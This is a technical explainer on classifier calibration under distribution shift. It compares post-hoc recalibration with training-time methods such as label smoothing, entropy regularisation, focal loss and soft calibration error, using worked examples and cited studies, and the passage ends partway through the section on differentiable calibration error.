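# Training for calibration versus post-hoc recalibration under distribution shift

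## Calibration, distribution shift and the two ways to improve confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labelling a mammogram as malignant or not, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. A neural-network classifier gives each class a probability, and the largest is its confidence in its prediction. A classifier is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when people act on these probabilities, for instance when a clinic sends only low-confidence scans to a doctor.

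A model that is well calibrated on one dataset can be poorly calibrated on another. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect malignancy in mammograms and chose its decision threshold on 3,221 British screening cases from one make of scanner. They then tested it on images from other manufacturers' scanners, which were absent from the development data. The network still ranked malignant images above benign ones about as reliably as before, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.29 on an unseen scanner, compared with 0.13 on the reference scans. On a scanner used in Hungary, the old threshold gave a Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.295. Because the ranking was largely intact, they could raise the index to 0.651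 at the same threshold by remapping the outputs, without using new labels or changing the order of the images.

Engineers can try to calibrate a network's probabilities during training or correct its outputs afterwards. Researchers disagree about which works better when the inputs change, partly because they use different measures and define change differently.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes computes one real number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

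$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the prediction. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in confidence, which is why correcting the logits alone can improve calibration so much.

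The definition in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, concerns only the predicted class. Writing $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $\hat P$ for its confidence, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p.$$

This is top-label calibration. Full calibration, sometimes called canonical calibration, is stricter. It requires that, among all inputs that receive the same vector of probabilities, every class occurs with the frequency the vector gives it. Suppose a model outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a group of images, and the three classes make up 60%, 10% and 30% of that group. The model is top-label calibrated on this group but not fully calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) uses the top-label version because it is more practical, and most of the literature does the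 same. However, top-label calibration does not guarantee that the model's other probabilities are accurate, such as the probability of the second most likely diagnosis.

Both definitions contain a probability taken over some distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on that distribution as well as on the model. A calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the distribution changes, even if the network stays the same.

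### Three measures, and ten predictions

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the top-label gap from a finite sample. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

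Take ten predictions on a two-class task, where confidence cannot fall below 0.5, and use two bins. Errors are in italics.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | *0.55*, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.80, 0.85, *0.90*, 0.95, 0.95, *0.95* | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is $0.4\times0.15+0.6\times0.233=0.20$. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, these errors would partly cancel, and the ECE would be 0.08, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.78 and the accuracy of 0.70.

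The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

In this form the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also divides by the number of classes, which makes every score a hundred times smaller on a hundred-class problem. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers normalize them the same way.

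Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability given to the true class $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat p_{i,y_i}$$

NLL is also the cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for training classifiers. For the ten predictions above, the Brier score is 0.505 and the NLL is 0.80. Both are worse than the scores for answering 50% every time (0.50 and 0.69), although the model is right seven times out of ten. The two errors made at 0.90 and 0.95 account for about two thirds of each score. If the error at 0.95 had been made at 0.999 instead, the NLL would have risen to 1.20, but the Brier score only to 0.52. One drawback of NLL that Ovadia and colleagues list is that it can put too much weight on extreme probabilities.

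Three models make the same ten predictions, seven of them right, and differ only in confidence. Model A is the one above. Model B assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every prediction. Model C assigns 0.6 to five predictions, three of them right, and 0.8 to the other five, four of them right.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

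ECE cannot distinguish B from C, though C is more useful because its confidence carries some information about which predictions will fail. ECE also doesn't measure accuracy itself. A model that always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, the best possible score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In a screening programme where 2.5% of images show a malignancy, this forecaster would give every image a 2.5% probability of malignancy.

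The Brier score and NLL escape this because they are strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The price is that they mix two things. Let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same output $f(X)$, and write the label $Y$ as a vector with a 1 for the true class. Then the expected Brier score splits exactly:

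$$\mathbb{E}\|f(X)-Y\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f(X)-C\|^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k C_k(1-C_k)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

NLL also splits into calibration error and refinement error, though the formulas differ. Refinement error is low when the outputs separate the classes well, even if the probabilities are miscalibrated. Models B and C have no calibration error in the example, so their scores of 0.42 and 0.40 are entirely refinement error.

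*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration error as the amount by which the best possible transformation of the outputs would lower the loss, and refinement error as the loss that remains. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) concludes that a correction applied after training can reduce only calibration error. Lowering refinement error takes a model that keeps more information about the input, or richer features and better data. If a network trained for calibration has a better Brier score on shifted images than one recalibrated after training, it may be better calibrated or it may simply recognise more of the images, and the score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

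### What can change between training and use

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, write it as two conditions, with $s$ for the source data on which the model was built and $t$ for the target data on which it runs:

$$P_s(X)\neq P_t(X),\qquad P_s(Y\mid X)=P_t(Y\mid X)$$

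A hospital that starts to see older patients is an example, provided that a given scan still means what it meant before.

If class frequencies change but the images within each class look the same, the probability of a label given the image must change. Covariate shift can also alter class frequencies, but it leaves that probability fixed. The mammography network's training set was enriched to 22.7% positive images, against 2.5% in the British reference set. By Bayes' rule, an image with a 50% probability of malignancy at the first rate has only about an 8% probability at the second. This difference is probably part of why the network's ECE was as high as 0.13 even on the familiar scanner. Labelling can also drift when readers at a new site apply other criteria to the same images, which again breaks the second condition.

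In a more extreme shift, inputs belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained to classify only animals and vehicles. No answer is correct, so ECE, Brier score and NLL cannot be computed. Researchers instead check whether confidence drops, or how well it separates these inputs from ordinary ones. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reserves "out-of-distribution" for inputs without a valid label, while Minderer and colleagues also use it for distorted or redrawn pictures of familiar objects.

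Most experiments on calibration under shift use artificially corrupted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in ten and a hundred classes respectively. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the corruptions for testing and discourage training on them.

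These benchmarks count as covariate shift because every damaged image keeps its label. They don't fit the definition exactly, since a heavily fogged photograph would almost never appear in the original data, and nobody can check what its label probabilities would have been there. They are convenient because researchers can adjust the severity of the damage and plot calibration against the size of the shift.

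Natural shifts have no adjustable severity and usually involve several changes at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, assembled eight tasks in which the scanner, the tissue stain, the location or the population changes between training and test. In their chest X-ray task, the scanner, the patients and the share of diseased cases all change together. In the mammography example, the move to the Hungarian scanner also changed the country and lowered the share of positive images from 2.5% to 1.8%. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic corruptions may not carry over to realistic shifts, which is a reason to consider the two kinds of evidence separately.

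### Two families and one question

Train-time calibration changes the loss or the training procedure so that the network's own probabilities are calibrated, for example by training on slightly softened labels. Post-hoc recalibration leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a correction to its outputs on held-out data, called the calibration set. Most commonly, the correction is a single number that divides all the logits. Kalampalikis and colleagues blur the distinction by training such a correction together with the network, but the distinction is clear enough for nearly every published comparison.

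In their standard forms, post-hoc and train-time calibration methods both assume that training, validation and test data come from one distribution. Guo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for post-hoc methods, and Dong and colleagues make the same point about train-time methods. Distribution shift violates the assumption, so theory gives neither approach an automatic advantage.

A fair comparison would give two teams the same labelled in-distribution data. One team trains a network for calibration. The other holds back part of the data as a calibration set, trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the rest, and then fits a correction on the calibration set. Both teams' probabilities are then scored on a shifted test set by ECE, Brier score and NLL, where lower is better. Neither team sees anything from that set before the scoring.

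In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues favoured training for calibration, based on tests with corrupted images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues concluded from tests on natural shifts that special training is unnecessary if one recalibrates afterwards. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a network trained for calibration can also be recalibrated post hoc. Whether the training still helps after recalibration is a separate question from whether it produces better raw probabilities than a recalibrated ordinary network. Some post-hoc methods also use extra images that were not available during training, so any advantage they show may be due as much to the extra data as to correcting after training.

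## When calibration survives a change in the inputs

Covariate shift does not always damage calibration. Dong and colleagues proved exactly when it does, in a result they call the expectation consistency condition. The condition uses the true probability that a prediction is correct given everything in the input. If 55% of scans that look exactly like a given scan show a malignancy, the prediction "malignant" for that scan has a true probability of 0.55, whatever the network's confidence. Under covariate shift, a network's accuracy at a given confidence stays the same if and only if its predictions at that confidence have the same average true probability on source and target inputs.

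Write $q(x)$ for the true probability that the network's prediction on input $x$ is correct, and $\hat P$ for its confidence. The condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}_s[q(X)\mid\hat P=p]=\mathbb{E}_t[q(X)\mid\hat P=p].$$

The proof is short. Accuracy at confidence $p$ is the average of $q$ over the inputs that receive this confidence:

$$\mathbb{P}_s(\hat Y=Y\mid\hat P=p)=\int q(x)\,P_s(x\mid\hat P=p)\,dx$$

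The network computes its confidence from the input, so once the input is known, the confidence adds no information about the label. The same equation holds on the target with $P_t$ in place of $P_s$. Covariate shift leaves $q$ unchanged, because the label probabilities for each input stay the same and a fixed network still predicts the same class. The two accuracies are therefore averages of $q$ that differ only in their weights. Dong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the full vector of probabilities and for each class separately.

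This condition is much weaker than requiring the inputs to have the same distribution. In an example from Dong and colleagues, each input is a single number $x$, which follows a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target. The true probability of class 1 is $1-0.5|x|$, and the model's output for class 1 is $1-0.25x^2$. (Both formulas give valid probabilities only between −2 and 2.) The inputs −1 and 1 both receive a confidence of 0.75. About 73% of the inputs with this confidence are at −1 in the source and 27% in the target, but the true probability is 0.5 at both points, so accuracy stays at 0.5. The model is overconfident by 0.25 both before and after the shift, which shows that expectation consistency preserves miscalibration as well as calibration.

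Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, had already studied the same equality across several domains, without assuming covariate shift. In their example, suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If the data included equal numbers of them from each hospital, the classifier would look perfectly calibrated, although it is calibrated in neither.

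### Easy and hard inputs with the same confidence

Suppose a task has easy inputs, which a network classifies correctly 95% of the time, and hard inputs, which it gets right 55% of the time. A "pooled" model gives both kinds a confidence of 0.85. A "split" model makes the same predictions but gives easy inputs 0.95 and hard ones 0.55. In the source data, 75% of inputs are easy, so accuracy is $0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.55=0.85$ and the pooled model is calibrated. In the target data, only 25% are easy, so accuracy falls to 0.65 while the pooled model's confidence stays at 0.85, a gap of 0.20. The split model stays calibrated at any mix because its confidence matches the accuracy on each kind of input.

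| Model | Easy/hard mix | Calibration error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 75/25 (source) | 0 | 0.1275 |
| Split | 75/25 (source) | 0 | 0.0975 |
| Pooled | 25/75 (target) | 0.20 | 0.2675 |
| Split | 25/75 (target) | 0 | 0.1975 |

The squared error here compares confidence with whether the prediction was right (1) or wrong (0). On the source, this error is $0.85\times0.15$ for the pooled model and $0.75\times0.95\times0.05+0.25\times0.55\times0.45$ for the split one. Both models have zero calibration error on the source, so their calibration error there cannot show which one will stay calibrated when the inputs change.

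The difference of 0.03 is grouping loss, the penalty for giving the same confidence to inputs with different true probabilities. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* divides refinement error into this loss and an irreducible part from the uncertainty of the labels. For squared error, grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same confidence, here $0.75\times0.10^2+0.25\times0.30^2=0.03$. On the target, the pooled model is worse by 0.07. Grouping loss again accounts for 0.03, and the other 0.04 is the square of the new calibration gap.

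Squared error favours the split model on source data, but the difference can be very small. If only 1% of source inputs were hard, a pooled model would need a confidence of 0.946 to be calibrated, and its grouping loss would be under 0.002. At the 25/75 target mix, its calibration gap would be almost 0.30. When hard inputs are rarer in the source, the weakness is harder to detect and causes a larger gap once those inputs become common.

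How much a particular shift matters can be written in one line. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common input $x$ is in the target than in the source. Rearranging the two averages gives

$$\mathrm{acc}_t(p)-\mathrm{acc}_s(p)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_s\bigl(w(X),\,q(X)\mid\hat P=p\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\mid\hat P=p]}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 1/3 for easy inputs and 3 for hard ones, and the formula gives −0.20. Accuracy at a given confidence changes only if the inputs that become more common at that confidence are systematically easier or harder than the rest. A shift towards darker photographs would not change it if dark and bright photographs with the same confidence were equally likely to be classified correctly.

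Often nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, so it helps to know when a score is safe against all of them. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proved that in the two-class case, the label probabilities at each score stay the same under every covariate shift if and only if the score is sufficient, meaning that all inputs with the same score have the same true label probability. The result assumes that the target contains no inputs that were impossible in the source. One direction of the proof restricts the source data to an arbitrary subset of inputs and uses that as the target. The pooled model in the example fails under such a restriction, since its accuracy drops to 0.55 on the hard inputs alone. A score that is not sufficient can still keep its label probabilities under some shifts, as the bell-curve example would if the inputs at −1 and 1 had slightly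 different true probabilities and the shift kept their proportions.

Real networks give the same confidence to inputs of unequal difficulty. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, tested 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet. They grouped images by confidence, divided each group into regions with a decision tree on the network's internal features, and compared the regions' accuracies on separate images. The comparison gives a lower bound on grouping loss. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. Most also had substantial grouping loss on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but there was little or none on ordinary ImageNet images. By eye, the regions appeared to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition.

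The near absence of grouping loss on ordinary images offers only limited reassurance, because unrealistic images may be too rare there to affect the estimate, like the 1% of hard inputs above. The estimate is also a lower bound, so it can miss differences that the decision tree fails to find.

### What recalibration and training can change

Post-hoc recalibration can correct the pooled model's average confidence. If the model had assigned 0.95 to every input, its gap would have been 0.10 on the source and 0.30 on the target, and lowering its confidence to 0.85 would reduce each gap by 0.10. But a correction that depends only on confidence must give easy and hard inputs the same new value, so it cannot match both the source accuracy of 0.85 and the target accuracy of 0.65. The label probabilities given the image are unchanged by the shift, but those given the confidence are different, so the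 shift is not a covariate shift with respect to the correction's input.

Experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues support this. They applied isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from confidence to accuracy, to the ConvNeXt network. This calibrated the network on ImageNet-R as a whole, but it remained strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. Recalibration did not change grouping loss across the networks they compared.

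Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it divides all the logits by one number and its effect depends on more than the largest probability. It can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the logits. For example, an input with logits 4, 2 and −6 has a confidence of 0.88, and one with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91. After division by 2, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.69. The order reverses because the first input has one strong competing class, while the second has two weaker ones whose combined probability grows faster as the logits shrink.

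*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that such reordering can easily happen when the scale of the logits changes. The reordering improves calibration under shift only if the pattern of the remaining logits tracks how hard the input is, and a single fitted number gives little control over that. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration without improving the ranking of predictions by their chance of being correct. Only corrections that also used the network's internal features improved the ranking meaningfully. The limit therefore applies to corrections that use only the outputs, and a post-hoc method with more information about the input could in principle separate easy cases from hard ones.

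Training can separate them too, since it determines which inputs end up with the same confidence. A calibration loss computed on source data doesn't require this separation, because it is zero for both the pooled model and the split model. Ordinary cross-entropy does distinguish the two models. Applied to whether each prediction is right, it is 0.42 for the pooled model and 0.32 for the split model on the source. In this example, the usual training objective therefore favours the split model, which is the robust one.

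The loss is also zero for a network that gives every input the same confidence, equal to its overall source accuracy, like the forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency. After a shift, that network's calibration gap would equal the entire change in its accuracy. Post-hoc methods can also correct source miscalibration, so any further advantage of training for calibration under shift has to come from how training changes the way the network groups inputs.

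### From source calibration to target calibration

It is tempting to pick the network with the lower calibration error on source data and expect it to be better calibrated after a shift. Spelled out, the inference needs three premises:

1. Network A has a lower calibration error than network B on the source.
2. Each network has the same accuracy at each confidence level on the target as on the source.
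3. The target inputs are spread over each network's confidence levels in the same proportions as the source inputs.

Together, these premises imply that A has the lower calibration error on the target. A source test set can establish the first premise. The third matters because ECE weights each bin by its size, so a shift can raise ECE just by moving more inputs into a badly calibrated bin. But the second premise fails for the pooled model. Under covariate shift, this premise is the expectation consistency condition, and you can't tell from a source calibration score whether it holds.

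Choosing a model by its calibration on the source can select the one that is worse calibrated on the target. For example, a slightly overconfident split model might assign 0.97 and 0.57 where 0.95 and 0.55 would be right. Its calibration error is 0.02 on the source and at every other mix. The pooled model's error is 0 on the source but 0.20 on the target.

Dong and colleagues measured how much the two errors can differ in practice. They calibrated networks on source data with a differentiable version of ECE, then tested them on a different kind of image.

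| Source | Target | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits and house numbers | MNIST handwritten digits | 0.015 | 0.162 |
| Art, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 0.038 | 0.223 |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | 0.015 | 0.558 |

The ImageNet network had the lowest source error of the three, by a small margin, and by far the highest target error. The tasks and networks differ, so these results don't rank the methods. They do show that a network with an ECE below 0.02 on the source can be very badly calibrated elsewhere.

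### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the probability of each label given the input to stay fixed, and natural shifts often change it. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, associates covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. Label shift, in which class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, is more typical when predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis from images usually predicts a cause from its effects, because the disease causes the appearance of the scan. Moreo gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier used during a pandemic that raises the share of infected patients. As with the enriched mammography training set, the probability of disease given the same image changes, so even a network that gave the exact probabilities for the source population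 would be miscalibrated on the new patients.

Hospital habits can have the same effect. Wald and colleagues mention the marks that technicians put on X-rays. If one hospital marks mostly the scans of sicker patients and another marks scans at random, the same marked image has different label probabilities at the two hospitals.

As with heavily fogged photographs, nobody can check what label probabilities a pencil sketch would have had in a source that contains only photographs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in these probabilities is ill-defined when source and target cover different inputs. Calling the change from ImageNet photographs to sketches covariate shift is therefore partly a convention. Even where covariate shift holds, someone with only source data cannot check the condition for calibration to survive, because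 it depends on which inputs the target contains. Dong and colleagues use unlabelled target images to train networks to come closer to meeting that condition. The calibration guarantee in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) requires knowing or estimating how much more or less common each input becomes in the target.

When the label probabilities do change, the change in accuracy at a given confidence comes partly from the new mix of inputs and partly from the new probabilities. Separating easy inputs from hard ones protects only against the change in mix. Suppose hard inputs become both more common and harder, with their true probability falling from 0.55 to 0.45. The split model's calibration error on the target is then 0.075, and the pooled model's is 0.275.

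The two parts can also cancel each other out. If the true probability for hard inputs rose to 0.80 on the target, perhaps because a new site had cleaner labels, the pooled model's accuracy would be about 0.84, close to its confidence of 0.85. The split model would still assign these inputs 0.55, and its calibration error would be 0.19.

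## What training for calibration changes in a network

Cross-entropy training keeps raising a network's confidence even after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training data. The cause is the gradient, which determines how each training step moves the logits. For a single example, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, give it as

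$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=\hat p_k-q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the target probability of class $k$. An ordinary label sets the target to 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. No finite logits produce those probabilities, so every step on the example pushes the true class's logit up and the others down.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, or passes through the data. The network classified every training image correctly by epoch 300, but its confidence on those images was still rising when training ended. Accuracy on new images does not rise as fast, so the network becomes overconfident.

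Most train-time methods weaken this push or stop it at some point. The main ones date from before 2025, and newer work builds on them. *FedLAS* (2026), for example, proposes a method based on entropy regularisation and tests it against label smoothing, focal loss and several variants of both.

### Label smoothing

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to improve accuracy, and it lowered their ImageNet error by about 0.2 percentage points. The method mixes each target with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

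$$q'_k=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient is zero when the network's probabilities equal these targets. Since softmax probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, the true class's logit then exceeds every other logit by $\ln(0.91/0.01)=\ln 91\approx 4.5$. With 100 classes, the targets are 0.901 and 0.001, and the gap is $\ln 901\approx 6.8$.

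If the ten-class network reaches a confidence of 0.99 on a training image, the gradient for the true class's logit is $0.99-0.91=+0.08$, so the next step lowers that logit. With an ordinary label, the gradient would be −0.01 and the step would raise it.

For two classes, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites label smoothing as cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logits. At a strength of 0.1, with $t$ for the true class's logit minus the other one, the loss is

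$$0.9\,\log(1+e^{-t})+0.05\,\log(2+2\cosh t).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.9. The second grows with the size of the gap, regardless of which class scores higher. The total is lowest at $t=\ln 19\approx 2.9$, a confidence of 0.95.

Smoothing also lowers confidences that are already below the cap. If the true probability of a class given the input is $\eta$, the loss-minimising output for that class is $(1-\varepsilon)\eta+\varepsilon/K$. In the ten-class case, an input whose most likely class has a true probability of 0.6 should get a confidence of 0.55.

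Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined the penultimate layer, whose activations the final layer turns into logits. Training images of the same class formed much tighter clusters with label smoothing than without it, and each image lay about equally far from all the wrong classes. On new CIFAR-100 images the clusters spread out again, so confidence still varied from image to image. Smoothing with a strength of 0.05 lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024, close to the 0.021 that temperature scaling reached. On ImageNet, a strength of 0.1 lowered it from 0.071 to 0.035, while temperature scaling reached 0.022.

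*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) attributes part of the improvement in calibration to smaller last-layer weights and features, which keep the logits small. It also finds that calibration suffers when the clusters become too tight, so the tighter clusters that smoothing produces can partly offset the benefit of smaller logits.

### Entropy regularisation, alone and with label smoothing

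Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when one class has all of it and highest when all classes have equal shares. Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss:

$$\ell=-\log\hat p_y-\beta H(\hat p),\qquad H(\hat p)=-\sum_k\hat p_k\log\hat p_k$$

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, borrowed the penalty on confident predictions from reinforcement learning, where it encourages a system to keep trying different actions. They also tried penalizing only predictions whose entropy fell below a threshold. This seemed to speed up training but added another setting to tune, and they mostly used the simpler version.

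*Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) showed that entropy regularisation is closely related to label smoothing. Both methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities $\hat p$ and the uniform distribution $u$, but they take the two arguments in opposite orders. Label smoothing uses $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\hat p)$, which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Entropy regularisation uses $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,u)$, which is at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or 2.3 for ten classes.

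The entropy penalty therefore has little force at high confidence. Suppose a network fits a training example and the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\beta\,\hat p_y\,g=1,$$

where $g$ is the gap between the true class's logit and the others. At $\beta=0.1$ the gap is about 10, and with ten classes the confidence is 0.9996. Label smoothing with the same nominal strength stops at a gap of 4.5.

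Roschewitz and colleagues also trained networks with both penalties at once, which gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities in their tests on natural shifts. They fixed the strengths at 0.05 for smoothing and 0.1 for entropy on every dataset, because nobody can tune them on a shifted test set in advance. With ten classes, smoothing at 0.05 alone would give the labelled class of a fitted example a probability of 0.955. Adding the entropy penalty lowers this probability to 0.92 and the logit gap from 5.3 to 4.7. The entropy penalty barely affects such an example when used alone, but smoothing keeps the logits in a range where the penalty still has some effect.

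### Focal loss

Focal loss, which came from object detection, multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the true class's probability grows:

$$\ell=-(1-\hat p_y)^{\gamma}\log\hat p_y$$

Focal loss with $\gamma=0$ is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma=3$, the gradient on the true class's logit is 38% of its cross-entropy value when that class has a probability of 0.5, and 0.4% when the probability is 0.9. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no influence on further training. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the last layer's weights were larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy early in training, but smaller later. They recommend $\gamma=5$ when the true class's probability is below 0.2, and $\gamma=3$ otherwise.

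*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) describes focal loss as implicit entropy regularisation, because it is always at least as large as a KL divergence minus $\gamma$ times the entropy. This lower bound is loose. With ten classes and $\gamma=3$, minimising the bound would hold a cleanly labelled example at a confidence of about 0.27, whereas focal loss keeps falling until the confidence reaches 1.

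Focal loss lowers confidence when the label is uncertain. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that its minimiser gives the most likely class the highest probability but does not in general match the true probabilities, and that it is underconfident in two-class tasks. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, use this to explain why focal loss helps calibration. They split it into a fixed map that raises confidence, followed by a proper loss. Training fits the raised probabilities to the data, but at test time the network outputs the lower probabilities it had before the map was applied. This underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that networks usually show on new data.

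Their article of the same name for the website AIhub (2024) shows that for two classes the map is close to temperature scaling. At $\gamma=3$, it multiplies the logit by a factor that stays between 3.3 and 4.

The losses can be compared by calculating which confidence minimises each of them, on average, in a two-class task where the predicted class has a given true probability:

| True probability | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, 0.1 | Entropy regularisation, 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
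|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Real networks are more confident than this because they fit a finite training set in which each image usually has a single label. For focal loss in particular, that makes every training example look like the bottom row.

### Making calibration error differentiable

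A more direct approach is to add the calibration error itself to the loss. This is difficult with ECE because it sorts predictions into bins. With the two bins used earlier, a prediction at 0.749 falls in the lower bin and one at 0.751 in the upper, so ECE can jump when a confidence crosses the edge, and the gradient does not reflect the jump.

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues replace hard bins with soft ones. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin, with a weight that depends on the distance between its confidence $c$ and the bin's centre $\xi_m$:

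$$u_m(c)=\frac{e^{-(c-\xi_m)^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how soft the bins are. With centres at 0.625 and 0.875 and $\tau=0.01$, a prediction at 0.74 has a weight of 0.62 in the lower bin, and one at 0.76 has a weight of 0.38. Each bin's mean confidence and accuracy become weighted averages, and its size becomes a weighted sum, so all three change smoothly with the logits. Training then minimises cross-entropy plus a multiple of this soft ECE.

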